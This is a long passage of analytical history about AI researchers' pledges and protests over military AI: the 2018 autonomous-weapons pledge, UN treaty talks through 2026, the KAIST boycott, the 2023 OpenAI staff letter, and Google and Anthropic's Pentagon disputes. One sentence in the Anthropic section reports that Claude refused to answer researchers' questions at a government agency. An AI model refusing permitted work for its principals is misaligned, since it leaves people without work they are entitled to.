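Suppose a cloud company has signed the pledge, and a customer rents its computers to train a drone to choose its own targets. If the company doesn't know this, it can fairly say that it sells computing as a utility sells electricity, without inspecting what customers do with it. Once it knows, it is supporting the weapon's development in the ordinary sense of the word, because it is supplying something the developers need and that it could refuse to supply. The comparison with electricity also fails if the company's engineers help the customer run the training.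 Google rented ordinary cloud computing, but not its AI products, to the contractor that replaced it on Maven, which shows how a company might try to separate selling computing from supporting a weapon. It is unclear from the pledge whether that would be enough.

A maker of defensive interceptors has the easiest case. Its machine selects and shoots down incoming missiles without human intervention, faster than a person could react, but Conn's announcement expressly excluded such systems. The company has a harder case if the same machine can also fire on aircraft with pilots, or if a customer asks for an update that lets it attack the people who launched the missile. Engineers who work on defensive systems worry about this. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, staff at OpenAI had doubts about counter-drone work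 that the company described as defensive.

### Who signed

At launch the institute counted over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries as signatories. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* puts the number of organisations at more than 170, and the report that DSIAC reposted puts it at nearly 300. By August 2026 the institute's page showed 5,218 signatures, roughly double the total at launch eight years earlier.

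The 2015 letter drew about four times as many signatures as the pledge, but most of the difference comes from the 17,190 endorsers who were not AI or robotics researchers. Among specialists the gap may be small, so the totals are weak evidence that people would much rather ask for a ban than promise something themselves.

The institute does not break the signatories down by job, so its figures don't show how many worked on or near weapons. Among those it publicised, Yoshua Bengio, Anca Dragan and Russell were university researchers at the time, while Elon Musk ran SpaceX, an established defence contractor. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary. DeepMind also signed as an organisation, and Google's later dealings with the Pentagon would put it in an awkward position. The XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions, and two learned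 societies had no weapons business to give up.

Clearpath Robotics, which built autonomous vehicles, was closer to the subject. Its co-founder Ryan Gariepy had long opposed lethal autonomous weapons. A company that can build machines that navigate rough ground on their own already has much of what a weapons maker needs. Researchers in computer vision, robot navigation and drone swarm control could also have found weapons work, whereas most people who study machine translation or medical records would have had to change fields.

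Even if all 2,400 individual signatories had been AI specialists, they would have made up between 1% and 11% of the world's supply, by the estimates Belfield found. Weapons makers could recruit from the rest. They also don't always need AI specialists because, as Anews points out, not all autonomous weapons use AI.

Organisations' signatures are harder to interpret, because an employee who never saw the pledge has not personally promised anything. University College London signed, for example, but the text does not make clear whether this bound its thousands of staff or only the university as an institution.

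### Treaty talks since 2018

The signatories wanted laws from governments to replace their own pledge, and the obvious forum was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members had opened formal discussions on autonomous weapons at a conference in December 2016. By April 2018, 26 countries, including China, had announced support for some kind of ban.

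The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty therefore also turned to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions pass by majority vote but do not bind states. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding agreement by 2026. The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons followed that autumn. A post titled *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* puts the 2023 vote at 152 in favour.

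In December 2024 the Assembly passed a second resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The resolution arranged informal talks in New York in 2025, which non-governmental organisations could join, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In December 2025 the Assembly passed the next resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states supported another in the Assembly's disarmament committee. Support has barely changed since 2024, and most of the remaining countries are firmly opposed or have little influence on the outcome.

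On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The pledge had covered the definition in half a sentence, but diplomats needed years to agree on one, partly because governments would have to live with the consequences of the wording. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Stop Killer Robots director Nicole van Rooijen accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the agreement.

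The convention's seventh review conference, in Geneva that November, was the last real chance to meet the 2026 deadline. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed starting negotiations. Partway through the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, and Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, The News International reported in *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

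Early on Saturday 21 November, after talking all night, the delegates agreed to spend two more years on the subject. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate is only to "develop" an agreement because some delegates had objected to the word "negotiate". A group of government experts will draft the agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Tegmark sharply criticised states for deciding "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, WFTV, 2026).

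The laws that the pledge's signatories found missing in 2018 still do not exist, and will not until at least 2028. The conference's president said the coming work would settle which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. A treaty that made this distinction would permit some autonomous weapons, and the pledge's signatories would then have to decide whether their promise still covered those weapons.

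### Whether anyone credits the pledge

The Associated Press quoted Tegmark, whose institute had organised the pledge, but didn't mention the pledge. Neither do the other accounts of the November conference, which credit the push for a treaty to Guterres, the Red Cross, Pope Leo XIV, campaign groups and the seven countries that made the proposal. In a statement to the UN in 2025, Stop Killer Robots said that "thousands of technology and artificial intelligence experts" supported a treaty. That could refer to the pledge, but it fits the much larger letter of 2015 at least as well, which the coalition had credited at the time with "swelling the ranks" of the movement.

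More countries want binding rules now than in 2018. Twenty-six favoured a ban before the pledge, and 98 supported a binding agreement in 2026, but these figures are not directly comparable because the later proposals would prohibit some weapons and only restrict others. Drones also became far more prominent in war over those eight years, which would have drawn governments' attention to the subject even without AI researchers' efforts.

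The consensus rule made it harder still for the pledge to influence the outcome. Winning over another 30 sympathetic governments would not have changed the result in Geneva, because three of the countries that objected were major arms producers. To change their position, the signatories would have had to persuade officials in Washington and Moscow, or leave those countries' weapons programmes short of engineers. There is no sign of a shortage. The Express Tribune reported in September that countries were already developing and using weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. Activists quoted by the Associated Press said that armies had deployed such drones in a few places, though not yet widely.

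### The Pentagon's drone-swarm contest

In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a contest with a $100 million prize for software that would let people control swarms of drones by voice. According to The Decoder, the contest has five phases over six months, beginning with software and moving on to real-world tests, with later phases that include finding targets and finally engaging them. A defence official said that how people and machines worked together would directly affect how lethal the systems were.

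Musk's company SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI entered a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone technology, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Musk had signed the pledge and both open letters. He also sat on the Future of Life Institute's board when it published the pledge, Meyer (2018) noted in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone*. In *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, Tangermann quoted Musk's promise and concluded that government money had outweighed his principles.

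Whether Musk broke the pledge depends on what the swarm would do after receiving an order. If an officer told it to attack a particular vehicle and it only worked out the flight paths, a human would have chosen the target. If the officer told it to clear a hillside and the drones selected whom to shoot, it would be a lethal autonomous weapon, and entering a contest to build its software would be taking part in its development. The published description doesn't settle which it would be, but the phases run from finding targets to engaging them, which makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Musk might also say that he signed as an individual and that the companies had promised nothing, but that is a weak excuse because he controls them and also promised not to "support" such weapons.

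OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded and later left, had a smaller part in the contest. The Decoder reports that it contributed only voice control, while SpaceX and xAI were working on the whole project. Voice control does not select targets, but a signatory on OpenAI's staff would have had to ask whether her work supported a weapon whose other parts selected them.

Google, by contrast, told the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing from the drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review, even though its proposal had been among the successful ones, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The pledge, which DeepMind had signed, may have influenced the decision, but the reviewers could equally have had Google's own policies or the protests of 2018 in mind. Someone at Google had also thought the contest acceptable enough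 to enter.

The Pentagon still had other candidates after Google withdrew. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also submitted a proposal, while it was arguing with the Defense Department about limits on military use of its models. Some of the companies able to do this work in 2026, including Anthropic and xAI, did not exist in 2018 and so could not have been among the pledge's original signatories.

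These cases all involve large companies that journalists watch closely, so they reveal little about the thousands of less famous signatories. Measuring compliance would require tracing a random sample of signatories, as Heyman and colleagues did for the Elsevier boycott. This would be much harder here because journal publications are public, while a weapons engineer's work may never be. A researcher who turns down a drone company's offer because of her pledge also leaves no public record.

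### A norm or a free gesture

Tegmark wanted to make these weapons as disreputable as biological ones, and there is some evidence that the pledge helped. Reporters used it to hold Musk to the words he had signed. A young engineer who doesn't want to work on autonomous weapons can point to thousands of people in her field, some of them eminent, who have publicly refused, which makes her own refusal look less eccentric if her manager presses her. The promise has no end date, so she can rely on it long after the publicity has died down.

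The case against the pledge is that most signatories gave up nothing they wanted. Roger Newton complained that people boycotting the SDI were renouncing money they would never have applied for, and his complaint applies more strongly here. The SDI pledge at least covered a large, existing fund with many applicants. The 2018 signatories could still take money from any military for anything except one kind of weapon, which few of them had been invited to build. They could work on surveillance, defensive systems, or targeting software that left the final decision to a human. Signing took a minute on a web page. The boycott of the South Korean university KAIST earlier that year demanded more of its target, because the researchers behind it named one institution and said what it would have to do.

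The objection is right about 2018, but a promise with no end date can become harder to keep after people have signed it. When Musk signed, there was no Pentagon contest of this kind to enter. By 2026 there was one with a $100 million prize and the prospect of much larger contracts, and his companies competed. Few of the other signatories run a defence contractor, so it would be unfair to judge them by him. But many who were students in 2018 are now experienced engineers, and armies now want autonomous drones, so some will be getting their first serious offers to build them.

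## Two threats with a stated condition: the KAIST boycott of 2018 and the OpenAI staff letter of 2023

Three months before the pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, a much smaller group of AI researchers boycotted one university, KAIST, and told its president what he had to do to end the boycott. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff told its board that they would leave for Microsoft unless it resigned and reinstated the chief executive it had just dismissed. KAIST's president answered within hours, and OpenAI's board settled in less than two days. Neither the physicists who refused SDI money nor Google's petitioners got results nearly as fast.

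### Fifty-seven researchers against one university

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, a state-run science university in South Korea, opened a research centre on AI and defence with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. In *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, Jun (2018) reported that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Twenty-five KAIST researchers would take part. A Hanwha official listed four projects: a command system, navigation software for an uncrewed submarine, an aviation training system and software for tracking objects.

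Jun also explained what autonomous arms were, mentioning armed quadcopters and weapons that find and kill targets without human control. Neither was on Hanwha's list. The boycott's organisers later conflated his explanation with the list, writing in a press release that KAIST had reportedly joined the competition by developing such weapons.

Critics asked KAIST for an explanation before proposing a boycott. On 5 March the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, copying KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, to ask whether the centre meant to develop fully autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, who had presented the 2015 open letter with Stuart Russell, also wrote to Shin. As far as Russell knew, neither the Campaign nor Walsh got a reply. Russell said in Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* that Walsh waited two weeks and then proposed a boycott.

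Walsh, Williams and colleagues (2018) declared in *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* that they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST". They would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to research projects involving it until Shin gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". As worded, the boycott began at once, although news reports described it as a threat. The letter lists 57 signatories from 30 countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, although the organisers gave the number as 56 in their press release.

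They planned to publish on 4 April, five days before governments met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. After a reporter contacted KAIST, it denied any intention of working on such weapons, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). Shin said he was "saddened". He promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, a phrase the signatories had used.

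Walsh did not accept this immediately. He told Times Higher Education that the reply left "some questions unanswered", and that he had been advised the centre was working on four autonomous weapons projects, including a submarine (*Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*, 2018). After he consulted the other signatories, the organisers announced on 9 April that the boycott was over. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces their press release.

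The boycott almost certainly produced Shin's statement. KAIST had apparently ignored two polite letters for a month, but it answered the boycott within hours. It is less clear whether Shin feared bad headlines or the loss of collaborators, because he replied before anyone had cancelled a visit.

### Whether the centre's work changed

KAIST said on 5 April that it would keep cooperating with Hanwha and continue its defence research, according to Park (2018) in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*. But according to Hsu's headline, the boycott ended the project.

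The description of the work did change, at least for a few days. Shin told Times Higher Education that the centre would develop algorithms for logistics, uncrewed navigation and aviation training, which left out object tracking and recast the command system as logistics. KAIST also removed the notice of the centre's opening from its website and described Hanwha Systems as an IT firm in a press release. Yet that same week, the Taipei Times (2018) reported the university's own list of the centre's subjects, which matched the four tasks from February: command and control, navigation for large undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and tracking and recognising objects.

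KAIST could keep all four tasks without breaking its word. The signatories had asked only for an assurance about one kind of weapon, not for Shin to close the centre, drop a task or let anyone inspect it. KAIST may never have planned to build such a weapon, in which case the boycott made it deny something it was never going to do. Walsh was more suspicious, writing in Gulf News' *It’s not too late to save the world from killer robots* that it was hard to imagine meaningful human control over an uncrewed submarine, but he still called Shin's reply "an overnight success". The two positions are compatible because software that steers a submarine need not choose its targets, though much depends on what somebody later adds to the submarine.

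Russell was more guarded, telling Hsu that this was the best result they could have hoped for "short of repudiating the contract itself". Many signatories thought they would have to keep watching KAIST to see whether the declaration meant anything.

In June KAIST set up a subcommittee on AI ethics and invited Walsh to speak at a workshop (Jun, 2018, *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*). He appeared on the programme, according to the British research project UnBias (2018). A KAIST research group had been studying AI ethics since 2016, so the boycott probably sped up an existing interest.

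KAIST's military work grew. In 2019 it won a seven-year project to run a Future Defense AI Research Center, according to KAIST's electrical engineering pages. In June 2020 it joined Hanwha Systems and others in a 19 billion won (about $16 million) government-led programme to develop swarms of uncrewed boats. In *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of 'Swarm Unmanned Surface Vehicle Technology'*, Lee describes the boats as able to perform combat missions about as well as humans. Another Hanwha company opened a centre at KAIST in 2023 to develop self-driving military vehicles, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*.

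These announcements don't prove that KAIST broke its promise, because a swarm of boats can navigate by itself and still wait for an officer's permission to fire. But an outsider can't tell from them who would give the order, and Shin's assurance included no way to find out.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. The board's duty was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, not to earn a return for investors. Its independent directors owned no stake in the business, though most of the staff did.

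- **Friday 17 November.** Four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman of the board, and he resigned that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
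- **Saturday 18 November.** Investors pressed for Altman's return, and the directors began talking to him.
- **Sunday 19 November.** The talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.
- **Monday 20 November.** Staff published their letter. It had about 500 signatures in the morning and more than 700 by the evening, out of roughly 770 employees. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.
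- **Tuesday 21 November.** Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised OpenAI's staff jobs that matched their pay. Late that night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return.

In the OpenAI letter, staff wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. They said they "may choose to resign" and take those jobs, and would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors, and reinstated Altman and Brockman. The second statement sounds like a promise to leave, but it set no date, and the word "may" in the first left each signer free to stay. The letter was closer to a threat to leave than to a petition, as Scott called it, and the threat did not depend on a minimum number of signatures.

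More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter, and by Monday evening at most 70 people had not, so each of them was fairly easy to identify. Jack Ruina had worried about this kind of pressure to sign in physics departments. At OpenAI, the signers also included most of the senior managers, and they were demanding the return of a chief executive who would notice who had supported him.

Later accounts suggest that some people felt that pressure. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that long-serving employees, who had the most money at stake, drafted the letter and called colleagues through Sunday night to urge them to sign. Toner, who had been on the losing side, said on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that staff had been led to believe the company would collapse unless Altman came back, and that some feared retaliation if they didn't support him. Even so, pressure can't easily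 explain 500 signatures by Monday morning, and many employees plainly wanted Altman back.

The employees also had a financial interest in Altman's return. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been arranging to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier in the year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

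One OpenAI employee told Business Insider that nobody had wanted to go to Microsoft. Another doubted that Microsoft would ever have paid staff for the stakes they stood to lose, and called the threat a bluff that worked. If the directors had refused, some signatories might have stayed or gone to other AI companies, but the directors could have found out only by risking the company.

The directors held out for better terms than the letter offered. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. The staff had suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as new directors. Taylor became chairman, but the other seat went to Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the law firm WilmerHale had found a breakdown of trust, but no conduct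 that required his removal. Altman rejoined the board the same day.

The staff therefore got the demand they cared about most and a compromise on the rest. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, also wanted Altman back, as did other investors. The letter added to this pressure by making clear that a board that refused would be left in charge of a company with almost no staff.

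### What made the threats easy to make and easy to meet

The researchers who threatened to boycott KAIST risked very little. None of the 57 worked at a South Korean institution, and a professor in Toronto or Ljubljana who stopped working with KAIST could still collaborate with researchers elsewhere. Much of the harm would have fallen on KAIST's other scientists and students, most of whom had nothing to do with Hanwha. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one centre, according to Crowder (2018). Including the whole university did help make the boycott effective, because the centre itself probably had no partners among the 57 to lose.

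OpenAI's employees risked far more than the KAIST boycotters, namely their jobs and equity stakes that for some were worth millions. Microsoft removed much of that risk by offering them the same pay, under the same boss, for much the same research. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology. Staying was also risky, since the share sale might collapse under the new management, so an employee could reasonably conclude that signing was the cautious choice.

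In both cases the target knew exactly who had to act. OpenAI's staff named the people they wanted back, and anyone could quickly check whether Altman was chief executive. The KAIST signatories asked Shin for a single assurance, and it was just as easy to tell whether he had given it. But they did not define "meaningful human control", so it is much harder to check whether KAIST kept the promise.

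Shin could comply with a few sentences, keep his contract with Hanwha and avoid contradicting the South Korean government. It had told a UN meeting in 2015 that it was "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems", as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had reminded the foreign minister. It took a stronger threat to move OpenAI's directors, who had to give up much more, including their seats and, in practice, their power to dismiss the chief executive. But they could do so overnight without losing money, and would otherwise have had little left to govern.

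### Why a threat made for safety is a different matter

The OpenAI letter is the best evidence so far that staff can influence a frontier lab by threatening to leave. OpenAI's staff were too numerous and skilled to replace, and they organised within a day. The board had to bargain with them even though it had legal authority over the company.

If staff at such a lab threatened to leave unless it postponed its next model by six months for more safety testing, the delay would probably make their own shares less valuable, at least in the short run. The demand would then cost them money instead of protecting a windfall. Senior managers, who signed the 2023 letter, would be the targets of this threat. Investors would side with management, which could offer bonuses to those who stayed, hire replacements, or hope that the campaign lost momentum over the next few months. Staff would also need a way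 to verify that the lab was testing the model properly and not just delaying its release.

Outside jobs would also give the engineers less leverage. A rival lab might gladly hire several hundred of them, given their experience, but it would want them to build the kind of model whose release they were trying to delay. Taking those jobs would punish their old employer but speed up its competitor, and refusing them on principle would leave the engineers with far fewer places to go than the staff of 2023, who could have continued their work at Microsoft.

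Supporters of safety pledges can fairly reply that such a threat might not need 90% of the staff. A few dozen people who know how to run the largest training jobs could be as hard to replace as several hundred others, and some may care more about catastrophe than about their shares. Most of those who signed the 2023 letter had sincere reasons, including loyalty to Altman and a belief that the board had endangered the company's mission, but signing was also in their own interest, so we can't infer from the letter how many would put safety ahead of their shares.

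In their letter, the OpenAI staff objected that the directors had told the company's leaders that letting it be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The signatories were themselves threatening to leave en masse, but they expected the company's work to continue under Altman at Microsoft. People who made the same threat for the sake of safety would have to want some of that work to stop.

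## Google staff try again, 2025–26

On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build weapons. The AI Principles it adopted after the Maven protest had ruled out "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. The revised Principles contain neither exclusion. They refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who co-wrote the announcement, later said that any project's benefits have to "substantially outweigh the risk of harm".

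Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from DeepMind in June 2026, disagrees. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) argues that a principle should rule things out in advance, so that nobody can make an exception when the benefits look tempting. Under the old wording, an engineer assigned to missile software could point to a rule, but now she would have to persuade her managers that the harm outweighed the benefit.

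Hassabis defended the change by saying the world was different from 2014, when Google bought DeepMind. Several companies' advanced models were now widely available, and he thought American technology companies had a duty to help defend the country, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*. He had also come to distrust fixed rules in general, and told his biographer that people who draw bright lines years ahead will probably draw them in the wrong places.

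DeepMind's staff had a particular reason to feel let down because, according to Hassabis, the 2014 sale agreement barred any military or intelligence use of the lab's technology. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reported that 200 employees, about 5% of DeepMind's staff, signed a letter in May 2024 urging the company to drop its military contracts. Google removed the weapons exclusion nine months after the letter.

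### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies. One was Anthropic, whose Claude models already ran on classified government networks. The Pentagon later asked its AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons, because it did not believe current models were "reliable enough", and for mass surveillance of Americans, which it considered a violation of fundamental rights. Harris and Cho quote the company's reasons in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The weapons exception was narrower than the 2018 pledge, because a company that objects only to unreliable models could change its mind when they improve.

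The Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February 2026 to back down, and Anthropic refused. That day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. This label allows the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using a company's products in their Pentagon work. According to Turner, the government normally reserves the label for compromised foreign firms. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court.

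Anthropic has won one case and lost the other. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called the first designation unlawful retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the California judge held that the first law requires a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. The appeals court did not dispute this, but found that the second law requires only a reasonable concern about risk. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that lives would be lost if Claude refused to cooperate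 during an operation, and the majority thought this fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought that the second law also required malice.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In October, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the Pentagon can remove Anthropic's products from its systems. The company's refusal also brought it customers. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude.

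### Three letters in nine weeks

Google's staff began organising before the Friday deadline. Turner and a few friends wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its work on Gemini, its main family of AI models. By 27 February more than 100 Google employees working on AI had signed, according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear* (2026). Turner puts the total at about 250. The signatories asked Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that allowed surveillance of American citizens or autonomous weapons without human oversight. Many of them also opposed warrantless surveillance of foreigners, but they left this out to improve their chances, a choice Turner now regrets.

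Staff at Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", at about the same time. An early count in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* was 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. The signatories hoped their leaders would "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands. The organisers also wanted staff at each company to know where the others stood. The Pentagon was negotiating with the companies separately, and an executive who expects a rival to give in has little reason to hold out. Employees who knew that their counterparts also objected could argue that the companies could hold out together.

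Such a letter can correct a false belief about what other people think, but it doesn't assure anyone of what they will do. None of the signatories had promised to stop work if their employer signed a deal. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal that same Friday. The company said its contract protected the limits Anthropic had wanted, though some analysts found wide loopholes. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later apologised for a deal he called "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. At least one senior employee resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT.

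On 27 April 2026 more than 560 Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking him to refuse all classified work. Organisers told the Financial Times that about two-fifths worked in the AI division and a similar share in the cloud division. More than 18 were senior staff, including directors and vice-presidents. The signatories argued that rejecting classified work was the "only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with harmful uses, which might otherwise occur without their knowledge. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that the letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May.

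The new demand was much broader than the one in February. Turner signed the letter but thought refusing all classified contracts was the wrong line to draw. One organiser claimed "almost total consensus against the programme in DeepMind", which is hard to reconcile with the number of signatures. About 225 of the 560 signatories worked at DeepMind, which had roughly 4,000 staff in 2024, if that year's 200 signatories were 5% of them. No doubt some sympathisers were afraid to sign and others had never heard of the letter. But Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who helped organise opposition to the deal, said her colleagues disagreed much more about military work in general than about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

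### What Google agreed to

Reports that Google had signed came out the same day, so the staff who wrote to Pichai were trying to stop a contract the company had already signed or was about to sign. Turner learned of the deal at 11:45 that night from a group chat. Google never announced it internally, and a week later many employees still did not know about it, the DeepMind researcher said.

The agreement was worth $200 million, according to a Reuters report relayed by Common Dreams. It let the Pentagon use Google's AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agreed that, without "appropriate human oversight and control", nobody should use the system for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. But Google gave up any right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asked.

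Legal specialists doubted that the stated limits bound the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, but Google's did not. He read Google's contract as requiring the company to remove any filter that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Bullock added that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other clauses might weaken its guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

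A Google spokesperson said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security. In a memo to staff, managers wrote that Google "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to. The company also said that providing its commercial models through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model, was responsible. Turner found this misleading because an ordinary customer's requests pass through Google's computers, where the company can check them for misuse, while he assumes the military would run Gemini on isolated machines that send nothing back to Google.

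Google left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest in February after an ethics review, though its official reason was "resourcing". Reviewers could assess that project because they knew its purpose. Under the April deal, they would have to judge uses that the Pentagon might never tell them about.

### Why the method of 2018 failed

Employees tried much the same approach as in 2018, with a petition, leaks to journalists and a few resignations, but circumstances had changed.

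| | Maven, 2018 | Classified deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported value to Google | $15 million over 18 months | $200 million |
| Petition signatures | Nearly 5,000 | About 1,000 by early May |
| Stage when staff petitioned | Work under way, with renewal still to be decided | Signed the day the letter went to Pichai, or shortly before |
| Google's published policy on weapons | None until June 2018 | Exclusion removed in 2025 |
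| Main competitors | Interested in the work | OpenAI and xAI had already agreed |
| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse | Google kept the contract |

The larger sum does not explain the executives' decision in 2026 very well, though it is the simplest explanation. In 2018 Google's sales team had expected Maven to lead to much bigger contracts. Google reportedly hopes to win $6 billion of AI deals by 2027, so it may again have been thinking of later contracts. Executives gave up large prospects in 2018, so they must have had further reasons for refusing to do so in 2026.

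Competition had changed more. In 2018 journalists could single out Google as the technology company helping to analyse drone footage. By the time Google signed in April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, and Emil Michael, a senior defence official, presented them as the industry's "counterstatement" to Anthropic. If Google had refused, the Pentagon would still have had a capable model. Other companies had been ready to replace Google in 2018 too, but in 2026 Google would also have been almost alone in refusing, and it had just seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic for doing so.

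Government pressure may have mattered most. Before Google signed, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its products. Turner warned in internal memos that Google was vulnerable too, because it held many government contracts and faced antitrust cases. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, had guessed that the company changed its principles in 2025 because it feared ill-treatment if it would not make weapons. He said he had no inside information, and Google publicly expressed pride, not fear. Microsoft's behaviour offers some indirect support for the view that pressure mattered. It filed a court brief backing Anthropic, which suggests it disliked the Pentagon's methods, but it still signed its own agreement.

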